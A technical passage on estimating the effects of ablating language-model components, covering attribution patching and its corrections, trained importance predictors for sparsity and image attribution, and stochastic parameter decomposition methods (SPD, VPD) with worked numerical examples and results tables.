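The reply is weaker when someone uses the scores to choose what to delete. In the running example, the Shapley values rank C lowest, as the regression coefficients do, although C is the only component whose removal alone lowers the output. Ding and colleagues' small network can predict the result of removing any set of layers, including the effects of interactions, but ranking the layers by Shapley value reduces those predictions to one number per layer. Searching the predictions for the best set to remove would account for the interactions,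 if the network predicts them accurately.

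## Estimating effects from gradients and correcting the errors

Random-mask regression and Shapley sampling need many runs of the ablated network. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the effect of patching each component without patching any of them.

The method uses the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation, which a single backward pass computes for all activations at once. Let F(a) be the output when a component has activation a, and let a′ be its activation on the other prompt. Patching changes the output by F(a′) − F(a). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve F with a straight line that has the same slope at a:

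F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · F′(a).

An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying each number's change by its own slope and adding the products. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run a backward pass on the prompt that would receive the patch.
3. For each component, multiply the difference in activation by the gradient.

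A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so estimating the effects from gradients takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in total, however many components there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda therefore estimates a 30,000-fold saving.

In the running example, y = 6(a + b − ab) + 2c, the gradients for A, B and C are 6(1 − b), 6(1 − a) and 2. With all three switches on, the gradients are 0, 0 and 2, the same as the single effects. The approximation has no error here because the output is linear in each switch when the others stay fixed.

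With everything off, the gradients are 6, 6 and 2. Integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input features, averages the gradient between two such endpoints. If all three switches move together from 0 to 1 and t is their position, A's gradient is 6(1 − t), which averages 3. The three averages are 3, 3 and 2, the same as the Shapley values. But if A moves alone while B stays on, A's gradient is always 0. A's average of 3 measures what A contributes while the other components change too, so it is not a better estimate of A's single effect.

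In a real network, F is curved. Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the name task in GPT-2 small. They were close for the outputs of attention heads but poor for the first MLP block and for the whole residual stream. Replacing the residual stream at one position changes almost all of the later layers' input at that position, and a linear estimate is less accurate over a large change.

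### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the gradient can miss an important component. The first is saturation, which occurs because attention weights come from a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a score of 6 gives a position a weight of 0.998, and patching a key would lower the score to 0 and the weight to 0.5. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so a linear estimate gives a fall of 0.015, about 34 times smaller than the actual fall of 0.498.

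Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about cities and countries, the fix brought many queries and keys much closer to their true ranks after the gradient had ranked them too low.

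The second problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −4.99, an error of 4%, the estimated total is 0.01, a twentieth of the true value.

GradDrop, their fix for cancellation, runs an extra backward pass for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −4.99, the estimate becomes 5 and the component no longer looks unimportant. The average is useful for making a shortlist, but here it would overstate the total effect, which is 0.2. Of the three neurons that benefited most from GradDrop on the cities prompt, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total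 effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues counted the runs each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by real patching. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried. The repairs improved it further, although GradDrop helped less when they averaged effects over many prompts.

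One of the alternatives was a linear predictor, which estimated each component's coefficient from runs that patched random subsets of components. The gradient needed fewer runs than this predictor to find large single effects. However, Kramár and colleagues compared only how the methods ranked components and did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were right.

Random subsets are still useful for checking the gradient estimates. After taking out the top-ranked components, a researcher can patch random subsets of the rest and calculate an upper limit (at 99% confidence, for example) on the largest effect the estimates could have missed.

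### Averaging gradients between two prompts

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) applied the method to edges, the connections between components. An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiving component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one separately is slow even in a small model.

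Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients to deal with flat regions, and called the result EAP-IG. It blends the word vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

score of edge (u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂z_v, taken at the blend k/m of the way from corrupted to clean.

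Here z_u and z′_u are the sending component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, z_v is the receiving component's input, and L is the loss. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method needs five backward passes instead of one.

Blending also allows a loss that measures how far the output has moved from the intact model's output. This loss is at its minimum of zero in the intact run, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

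With few steps, the choice of blends affects the result. In the running example, moving all three switches together in five steps and taking A's gradient at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives an average of 2.4. Taking it at the midpoints, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, gives exactly 3. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for this reason, and they require no extra compute.

Hanna and colleagues tested the scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small by keeping only a few high-scoring edges and corrupting the rest. The edges that EAP-IG selected preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain EAP on every task, but on some tasks scores from real patches did better than both. This tests the edges as a set rather than the individual estimates, and a path on which everything changes together may be better suited to that than to predicting the effect of one patch. *MIB*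 (2025), a benchmark for such methods, also includes a version of EAP-IG that blends activations one layer at a time, which takes longer in deep models.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides an output among the inputs that produced it. The activation difference is then multiplied by this coefficient. In practice, the method treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, including attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step.

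This can help, for example, with neurons that use GELU, a common activation function that multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −0.75, the factor is 0.227 and the output is −0.17, but the curve is almost flat. The gradient therefore predicts almost no change if a patch moves x to 0, but the output actually rises by 0.17. Relevance patching keeps the factor at 0.227 and correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. Its prediction would generally be only approximate for a patch to another value.

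The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. On 100 name-task prompts in GPT-2 Large, it raised the correlation between estimated and real patching effects for MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. It also did better on the residual stream across eight models, but gained less on attention outputs. This may be partly because holding the attention weights constant discards any effect that works by changing where a later head attends.

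Attribution patching and EAP-IG need a corrupted prompt that aligns with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) also points out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a corrupted prompt. It starts with the vector that converts the final activation into the chosen token's logit, and carries it backwards through a simplified version of the network. At each layer, it uses weights that sum to 1 to divide the signal between the routes that pass on content and those that control it, such as gates and attention scores. A component's score is the product of its activation and the vector that reaches it.

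This takes one forward and one backward pass. Since there is no second activation for comparison, the score is closer to an estimate of zero ablation than of patching. Jantsch and colleagues tested it on input words in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the probability of the right answer in two cases: keeping only the highest-scoring words and removing those words. On factual prompts, the average gap was 28.1 points, against 19.6 for the best competing method and 14.6 for integrated gradients. They report that the method also outperforms existing ones on internal components.

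These corrected methods give different results. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same prompts with EAP-IG and relevance patching, and the average rank correlation was 0.36. For the same task, the two methods selected sets of heads and MLP blocks that shared 23% of their combined members, whereas EAP-IG's sets for two different tasks shared 56%. The two methods therefore cannot both be close to real patching in these models, and a good result on the name task is weak evidence for other tasks.

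### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error directly. Let δ be the change in activation, a′ − a. The next term of the Taylor expansion is

½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Suppose a later layer squares a component's activation, and a patch lowers it from 3 to 1. The output really falls by 8, from 9 to 1. The slope at 3 is 6, so the gradient predicts a fall of 12. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct 8.

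The correction has to account for the whole network after the patch. Zhang and Wang found that a neuron's own curvature was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the final output, which was between 2 and 66 times as large. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

If δ is large, the curvature at the starting point may not describe the rest of the path. A multi-step version divides the path into K parts and corrects each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The integrated gradients in the table follow each head's own path.

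| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The one-step correction lowered the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task, by between 4% and 92%. In the other, Pythia-410M on the name task, it overshot and doubled the error, but using five steps instead of one fixed this.

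On factual prompts, most of the error remained in every model. This is surprising because integrating the gradient along a component's own path gives the exact effect if the steps are small enough. The output may change very abruptly along the path, or the estimates and measurements may be for slightly different interventions.

Zhang and Wang identify unreliable estimates by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. In the squaring example, this reliability score is 4/12, or 0.33. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. In one successful case, a GPT-2 head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by gradient estimate. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

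They recommend correcting only the flagged components, which on GPT-2 captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But computing the score for every component already includes computing a one-step correction for each, so flagging saves compute only if the correction has several steps.

Exact patching is also a strong alternative to the second-order method. The second-order method needs at least one further backward pass for each component, while exact patching takes one forward pass per component and has no approximation error. Zhang and Wang compare their method's compute mainly with that of integrated gradients, which is easier to beat.

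### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces GUIDED-AP, which uses real patches to learn to predict the error of each gradient estimate instead of predicting the effect from scratch. It relies on two patterns. Many components' errors tend to have the same sign on a given prompt, and each component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

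For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw a sample of 64 evenly from the groups.
3. Patch these 64 exactly and find the median error, meaning the median of the real effect minus the estimate.
4. Patch another 192 components exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
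5. Add the median error to the estimates of all the components left unpatched.

Using the median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, adding the median of 0.03 would improve most estimates, whereas adding the mean of 0.20 would make most of them worse. The median gave better results than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

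The sample also has to represent the components being corrected. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the 256 components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of the nine combinations.

The main comparison is with a simple alternative that spends the same time patching the components with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates alone. The advantage of GUIDED-AP over this alternative is

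total error saved = H − E − C.

H is the error that the best common shift would remove. E is the part of that reduction the method loses because the shift it estimates from a sample differs slightly from the best one. C is the error that patching more of the components with the largest estimates would have removed. On Gemma-2-9B, the sampled shift achieved 96–97% of the best shift's reduction, so E was small.

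Zhang and colleagues tested all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, on 100 prompts per task. At matched runtime, GUIDED-AP lowered the average error by 17% on the name task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11–24% on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B. The error reductions on Gemma fell to 10–23% when the same estimates were scored against effects calculated with higher numerical precision.

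A smaller comparison on 30 Gemma prompts per task included the other repairs. Each reported error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects, and each time is for one layer of one prompt.

| Method | Error, names | Seconds | Error, facts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
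| AtP\* and patching its largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| One-step second-order correction | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step second-order correction | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight steps | 1.31% | 147.1 | 1.76% | 146.6 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

The second-order and integrated-gradient methods corrected only 256 neurons per layer, which limited how much they could reduce the total error. The five-step correction of those 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one curvature calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches, though the patches ran in batches of 16 and the curvature calculations ran one at a time.

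In the table, plain attribution patching was already within 2% by this measure, so GUIDED-AP's 26% reduction in error is small in absolute terms. GUIDED-AP also did not improve the search for the ten most important neurons, which both it and the simple alternative found almost perfectly.

Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on the task. On the name task, the simple alternative needed 2,416 patches and took 7.9 times as long as GUIDED-AP to bring the error below 1%. On subject–verb agreement, the alternative needed only 32 patches and was faster than GUIDED-AP. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP did not bring the error below 1% with its 256 patches.

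### Reusing errors from earlier prompts

To correct for errors that recur across prompts, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each task, this time on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then estimated each head's average effect over 100 new prompts by averaging its gradient estimates and adding its mean error from calibration. This required no patches on the new prompts.

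On factual completion, the correction reduced the error in the average effects by 75% on Qwen3 and 79% on Qwen2.5, although only 13–18% of the heads had any calibration measurements. Across all the tasks, averaging the effects measured with the same patches, without using the gradient, produced 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as using those patches to learn the gradient's errors.

The same correction failed on other tasks. It increased the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues could not establish a gain for subject–verb agreement in either model. They also could not establish that the correction helped identify the ten heads with the largest average effects.

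A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the real average error and is less than twice its size. If a head's average error is 0.10, adding 0.15 reduces the error to 0.05, but adding 0.25 increases it to 0.15. The calibration step measured heads mainly on prompts where their gradient estimates were large, so the errors it recorded may not have been typical. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the failure on the name task. Choosing calibration heads at random would avoid the bias, but would use more patches on heads that hardly matter.

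The recurring errors can also help in choosing which heads to patch on each new prompt. This choice depends on the size of the error, not its sign, so Zhang and colleagues fit a separate model that predicts the size from the gradient estimate and the identity of the head. With 16 patches per prompt, choosing heads this way lowered the error by 12% on Qwen3's name task compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates. It raised the error by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5, and by about a fifth on factual completion in both models. On factual completion, the heads with the largest estimates already included most of those with the largest errors.

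They tried replacing the exact calibration patches with randomised estimates of curvature. With 128 patches per prompt, this version lowered the error on factual completion by 31–35%. But a lower average error did not always mean a better shortlist of heads. In one setting on Qwen3's name task, the error fell by 11% while the share of the top ten heads that it found dropped from 99.2% to 97.0%.

Calibration takes compute, and only a long analysis saves enough to make up for it. Zhang and colleagues project that correcting average effects, in the cases where it works, saves more compute than it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learning which heads to patch reaches that point after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at 16 patches each, across both kinds of calibration. For 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was always the better use of the time.

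### Choosing between a gradient, a correction and a patch

Plain attribution patching followed by exact patches of the top candidates is usually enough to find a short list of important heads or neurons. Recomputing the attention weights is worthwhile if the components are queries or keys, and GradDrop is worthwhile if the study uses only one pair of prompts. Exact patching is better for whole layers or the residual stream, because there are few components to patch and the straight-line estimate is least accurate there.

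Exact patching is also practical for small studies of small components. Patching every neuron in one Gemma-2-9B layer took one or two minutes per prompt. For 1,000 prompts, this would take 15 to 35 hours per layer, while GUIDED-AP would take less than an hour. A correction is therefore most useful when someone needs accurate effects for thousands of components on many prompts, not just a list of the components with the largest effects.

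A sample of about 64 exact patches, spread over small and large estimates, can show whether the gradient estimates need correcting. If the errors are small compared with the effects of interest, the estimates can be used as they are. If most errors have the same sign, adding the median error to each estimate should help. If the errors are large and vary in sign, adding the median will not fix them, and the components that matter need exact patches. The second-order correction makes sense mainly where exact patches are unusually slow or hard to run. Learning errors across prompts requires thousands of prompts for one task and a test on prompts not used for calibration.

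All of these accuracy tests concern single effects. In the running example, the gradients in the intact network miss the 6 units that A and B supply together. Correcting each component for its own curvature does not help, because the output is linear in a when b is fixed, and in b when a is fixed. The missing 6 comes from the mixed second derivative, which is the rate at which A's slope changes with B. Zhang and Wang leave such terms out because there are too many pairs to compute.

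Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee accurate results for interventions on a whole circuit. For example, when Shah and colleagues ablated image filters jointly, gradient-based methods predicted the effects even less accurately than leave-one-out did.

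## Training a network to predict importance on each new input

Fitting a regression to random ablations requires a new set of runs for every input. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 runs per image for CIFAR-10, so scoring 10,000 images at that rate would take 500 million runs. Amortisation, which FastSHAP applies to input features, avoids this by training one predictor on ablations of many inputs. The predictor then estimates importance on a new input using only information from a run without ablations.

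If training takes T runs and direct measurement takes D runs per input, the predictor starts to save compute after about T/D inputs. The saving is useful only if the new inputs resemble the training ones, since no ablation is run on the new inputs to correct a wrong prediction.

### Skipping parts of a language model

Engineers have used similar predictors since at least 2023 to make language models faster. Generating a token normally uses every head and neuron, although many contribute little to that token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, tested how many were needed by running OPT models with up to 175 billion parameters twice on each input. They recorded which heads and neurons had large outputs in the first run, then used only those in the second. For a given token, they could switch off up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons on average and still get similar results.

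This check saves no time, because the first run uses the whole model. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small two-layer network for each attention and MLP block:

1. Run the full model on 500 samples of text, and record each block's input and the size of every head's or neuron's output.
2. Label a head or neuron 1 if its output reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train the small network to predict these labels from the block's input.
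4. When generating text, compute only the heads and neurons that the network selects.

The prediction has to be fast, since one MLP block of OPT-175B takes only 0.2 milliseconds. Each small network therefore runs one layer ahead, in parallel with the main model. This works because the residual stream changes direction very little from one layer to the next.

The small networks were between 93% and just over 99% accurate, depending on the layer. These figures may overstate how well they predict, because if 95% of neurons are off, always answering "off" is right 95% of the time. The model's own performance is better evidence. Its average accuracy across tasks did not fall until it was skipping 75% of its heads and neurons. At that level, it generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with an optimised Nvidia library.

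However, these labels measure the size of an output, not the effect of removing it. A head may write a large vector that later layers do not use, or a small one that they amplify.

Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024), in *ShadowLLM*, trained on a score closer to an ablation effect. For a head with activation A, the score is

Σ_j | A_j · ∂L/∂A_j |,

where j runs over the numbers in A and L is the loss. Without the absolute values, this would be the size of the gradient estimate for setting A to zero, the same calculation as attribution patching with zero as the replacement. Akhauri and colleagues also replaced the separate networks with a single one, which reads the first layer's attention output and scores all the heads and neurons in later layers.

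The best score for choosing what to remove can be hard to predict. In OPT-1.3B, a score based on squares of the same products preserved the model's quality best at up to 50% sparsity (the share of parts skipped), but the trained network's rankings had a correlation below 0.7 with the true ones. A score based on second derivatives had about four times as many extreme values and was also hard to learn. The absolute-value score was easy to predict and still worked well.

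The table compares versions of OPT-13B at 50% sparsity.

| Method | Time (ms) | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2,609 | 58.3% |
| Skipping the same parts on every input | 2,014 | 55.3% |
| Deja Vu-style networks trained on output size | 2,981 | 59.3% |
| ShadowLLM | 2,562 | 61.2% |

ShadowLLM was 14% faster than the Deja Vu-style version but only 2% faster than the full model. It was also more accurate than the full model, which is surprising because it only removes parts of that model. This is probably because the training examples came from the same seven tasks, so the network could learn which heads help with them.

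Later tests were less favourable to skipping. *Sirius* (2024) found that 50% sparsity significantly reduced accuracy on reasoning, coding and world knowledge, even in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and introduced a method to correct the errors. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger instruction-tuned models tolerate more sparsity. In a small reasoning model, though, high sparsity made some answers so long that they hit the output limit.

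Newer predictors differ mainly in how they are built. *Fast Forward* (2026) selects neurons for a whole block of prompt tokens at once, but still takes its training labels from activation sizes. In *SVDP*, Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026) derive the predictor from the model's weights instead of training it. In models whose MLP activations were already about 90% sparse, the predictor made generation up to 1.8 times as fast and lowered mathematics and coding scores by less than 1%. *Continual LLM Upcycling* (2026) trains the predictor inside the model, so the other weights can adapt to what it skips. None of the three learns from measured ablation effects.

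### Learning from ablations of image regions

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) train on measured ablations, but they ablate image regions instead of components. Their method, vStream, is for models that reason at length about an image. It estimates which regions each reasoning step depends on while the model is still writing.

They divide the image into regions, typically between 16 and 128, and ablate a region by stopping every head from attending to it. The effect is the fall in the log-probability of the reasoning step. To predict it without an ablation, they use attention weights that the model has already computed:

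predicted effect of region k = Σ_h w_h a_hk.

Here a_hk is the average attention from head h to region k during the step, and w_h is a learned weight. Suppose there are two heads, with weights of 3 and 0.5. A region that gets 0.4 from the first head and 0.2 from the second scores 1.3, while a region with these amounts reversed scores 0.8, although both get the same total attention. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads needs 1,152 weights, which stay the same for every image.

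Kang and colleagues learned the weights by applying 32 random masks to each of 2,000 examples and maximising the correlation between predicted and measured effects. This took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. Ablating 64 regions one at a time takes 64 runs per reasoning step, so using the predictor instead would save as many runs as the 64,000 used in training after about 1,000 steps.

Across four models, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.70 to 0.72. The best gradient-based method scored 0.69 to 0.71 but took about 100 times as long, and average attention scored about 0.40. Random scores got about 0.30 when they should average zero, so these numbers are better for comparing methods than for judging each method's accuracy. In a separate comparison of predicted and measured effects, R² was 0.65.

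The weights depend partly on the task. In one model, correlations were 0.70 to 0.74 when the weights were trained and tested on the same kind of task, such as mathematics or reading documents, and 0.53 to 0.65 when they were tested on a different kind. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the difference.

Predictions also became less accurate about a fifth of the way through reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, perhaps because the training examples included only correct answers. Kang and colleagues suggest using this drop as an early warning, but it also makes the method least reliable when a user is trying to find out what went wrong.

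A head's weight does not measure its importance. The weight can be large because the head attends to the same regions as important heads, even if ablating the head would change nothing.

### Learning the components as well

All of these predictors work with parts that someone chose beforehand. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), instead train the components and the predictor together. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of pieces:

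W ≈ U_1V_1ᵀ + U_2V_2ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that measures how strongly its input points along V_c and writes an output in the direction U_c. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, because a network can store more mechanisms in a matrix than the matrix has dimensions.

For each input, the causal importance function gives every piece a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, ablating the piece by any amount should leave the output unchanged, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. If g is 1, the piece has to stay intact. If g is 0.95, ablating up to 5% of it should be harmless. So g limits how much of a piece can be ablated, but doesn't measure the size of the piece's effect. In the running example, C adds 2 units and must have a g of 1, but a component that added 200 units would have the same g.

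Nobody has to supply the correct values of g. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and compute g for every piece.
2. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each piece, and set its mask to m = g + (1 − g)r. With g = 0.6, for example, the mask falls somewhere between 0.6 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by its mask, add the pieces up to form new weight matrices, and run the network with these.
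4. Measure how far the output is from the original. This is the reconstruction loss.
5. Adjust the pieces and the causal importance function to reduce the total loss.

The total is

L = L_weights + β_1 L_all + β_2 L_layer + β_3 Σ_c |g_c|^p.

L_weights measures how far the pieces are from adding up to the original weights. L_all is the reconstruction loss with every matrix masked, and L_layer is the same loss with one matrix masked at a time. Without the last term, the penalty on g, setting every g to 1 would be a perfect solution because it would prevent any ablation. The penalty pushes each g down, so a g should stay high only where ablating the piece would do damage.

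In SPD, the causal importance function consists of one tiny network per piece. Each network takes a single number, the strength of the input along V_c. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew or could predict.

| Network | Expected mechanisms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stores 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 columns of weights | 5 pieces matching the columns in direction, and in size to within 1% |
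| The same, with an identity matrix in the middle | 5 columns, plus 2 pieces for the identity matrix | 7 pieces |
| Computes 100 functions with 50 neurons | One mechanism per function in the input weights | 100 pieces, one per function |
| Computes about 100 functions across two or three layers | One mechanism per function, spread over the layers | Correct groups of pieces, but sensitive to the random seed |

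In the first two networks, SPD could use 20 pieces per matrix but left the extra ones close to zero. An earlier method that estimated importance from gradients made the pieces about 10% too small in the first network and failed on the second.

The strength of the penalty also matters. In the third network, too weak a penalty led to many pieces being rated important for the same input. Too strong a penalty pushed g well below 1 for pieces that the network needed, and the reconstruction got worse. A researcher can recognise both mistakes in a small network with known mechanisms, but for language models there is no complete list of correct mechanisms to check against.

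### Why random ablations are not enough

Random masks can hide the importance of backups. In the running example, suppose the causal importance function gives A and B a g of 0 and C a g of 1. The masks a and b then vary independently between 0 and 1, and the output falls by

6(1 − a)(1 − b).

The average fall is 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5, but the largest, with both substitutes fully ablated, is 6. The gap widens with more substitutes; with five, the average fall is 6/2⁵, or about 0.19, and the largest is still 6.

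Training balances this loss against the penalty on g. Suppose the penalty is β per unit of g and the reconstruction loss is the average fall in output. Raising A's g from 0 to 1 adds β to the penalty but removes the whole loss, since A can supply the 6 units alone. With random masks, treating both A and B as unimportant therefore gives a lower total if β is above 1.5. If training used the worst mask each time, β would have to be above 6 for this to happen.

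Even the correct solution can be misleading, because it gives one of A and B a g of 1 and the other a g of 0, and either choice is equally good. If A gets the 1, B looks unimportant although it can do the same job, and A looks essential although removing it alone changes nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey note that self-repair can cause this mismatch between A's g and the effect of removing A alone.

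VPD, the 2026 successor to SPD from Bushnaq and colleagues, adds adversarial ablations, which are masks chosen to do as much damage as possible. A search finds these masks by repeatedly adjusting the random numbers r to increase the reconstruction loss. It cannot push a mask below g, so it can only ablate pieces as far as the causal importance function allows. Training gives the random and adversarial losses equal weight.

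Testing many combinations of ablations also prevents training from creating a separate piece for each training text and marking it as important only for that text. Otherwise, these pieces could reproduce each output without revealing how the network works. VPD's masks can leave any of the unimportant pieces switched on, so the pieces would interfere with one another and spoil the output.

But a search with complete freedom would be too strict a test. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each add or subtract 0.01 at random. With all of them on, their total is typically about 1 in either direction, but removing only the negative ones leaves a total of about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how closely the search can adapt to one text, so that it targets systematic faults instead. In training, the search adjusts r three times per batch of texts and carries the values over to the next batch.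 In evaluation, it starts afresh but has to use the same values for every text in the batch.

VPD also penalizes pieces that are important very often, to split up those that do several unrelated jobs. Its causal importance function is a single eight-layer transformer that reads the activations entering every decomposed matrix, at every position in the text. Its published dimensions imply that those eight layers have about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the language model it was built for. VPD replaces a search through combinations of pieces that would take far too long to run for every token, but with a function this large, it doesn't make the language model faster.

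### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use had a g above zero at each token. They then measured how well the model predicted text with different masks. The last column shows how much of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

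| Masks | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each piece multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 takes the model's performance back to where it was after about 12% of its training. Together, the pieces with a g of zero still do something useful. Random masks do less damage because, on average, they leave half of each of those pieces in place.

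Adversarial masks do much more damage. The next table gives the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore worse than uniform guessing, even though the search ablated only what the causal importance function allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust than this but don't know how robust it needs to be. They suggest judging it on the ablations people would realistically make when studying or editing a model.

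One case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows how the choice of masks can change an explanation. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating the output pieces of one attention layer at the last position lowers this to 0.015. They used adversarial masks to find a set of pieces sufficient for the prediction. When they tested this set with adversarial masks, removing the same attention pieces lowered the probability to 0.021, close to the original 0.015. When they instead switched off everything outside the set, removing those pieces left the probability at almost 1, so this simpler test would have wrongly suggested that the attention layer didn't matter.

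They also compared VPD with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers using only a few active units. With all four MLP layers replaced, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while VPD had been trained to reproduce the final output. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD no longer did consistently better, though its performance depended less on being tested the way it was trained.

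VPD's advantage over the transcoders was clearer when given more capacity. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half or four times the standard number available, while the transcoders used nearly every unit they were given, often by splitting one pattern into several narrower ones. This suggests that VPD's pieces depend more on the model than on how many pieces are available, though the count could be stable even if they were the wrong pieces.

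As a test of practical use, Bushnaq and colleagues hand-edited one piece that was important mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but it also changed some other predictions.

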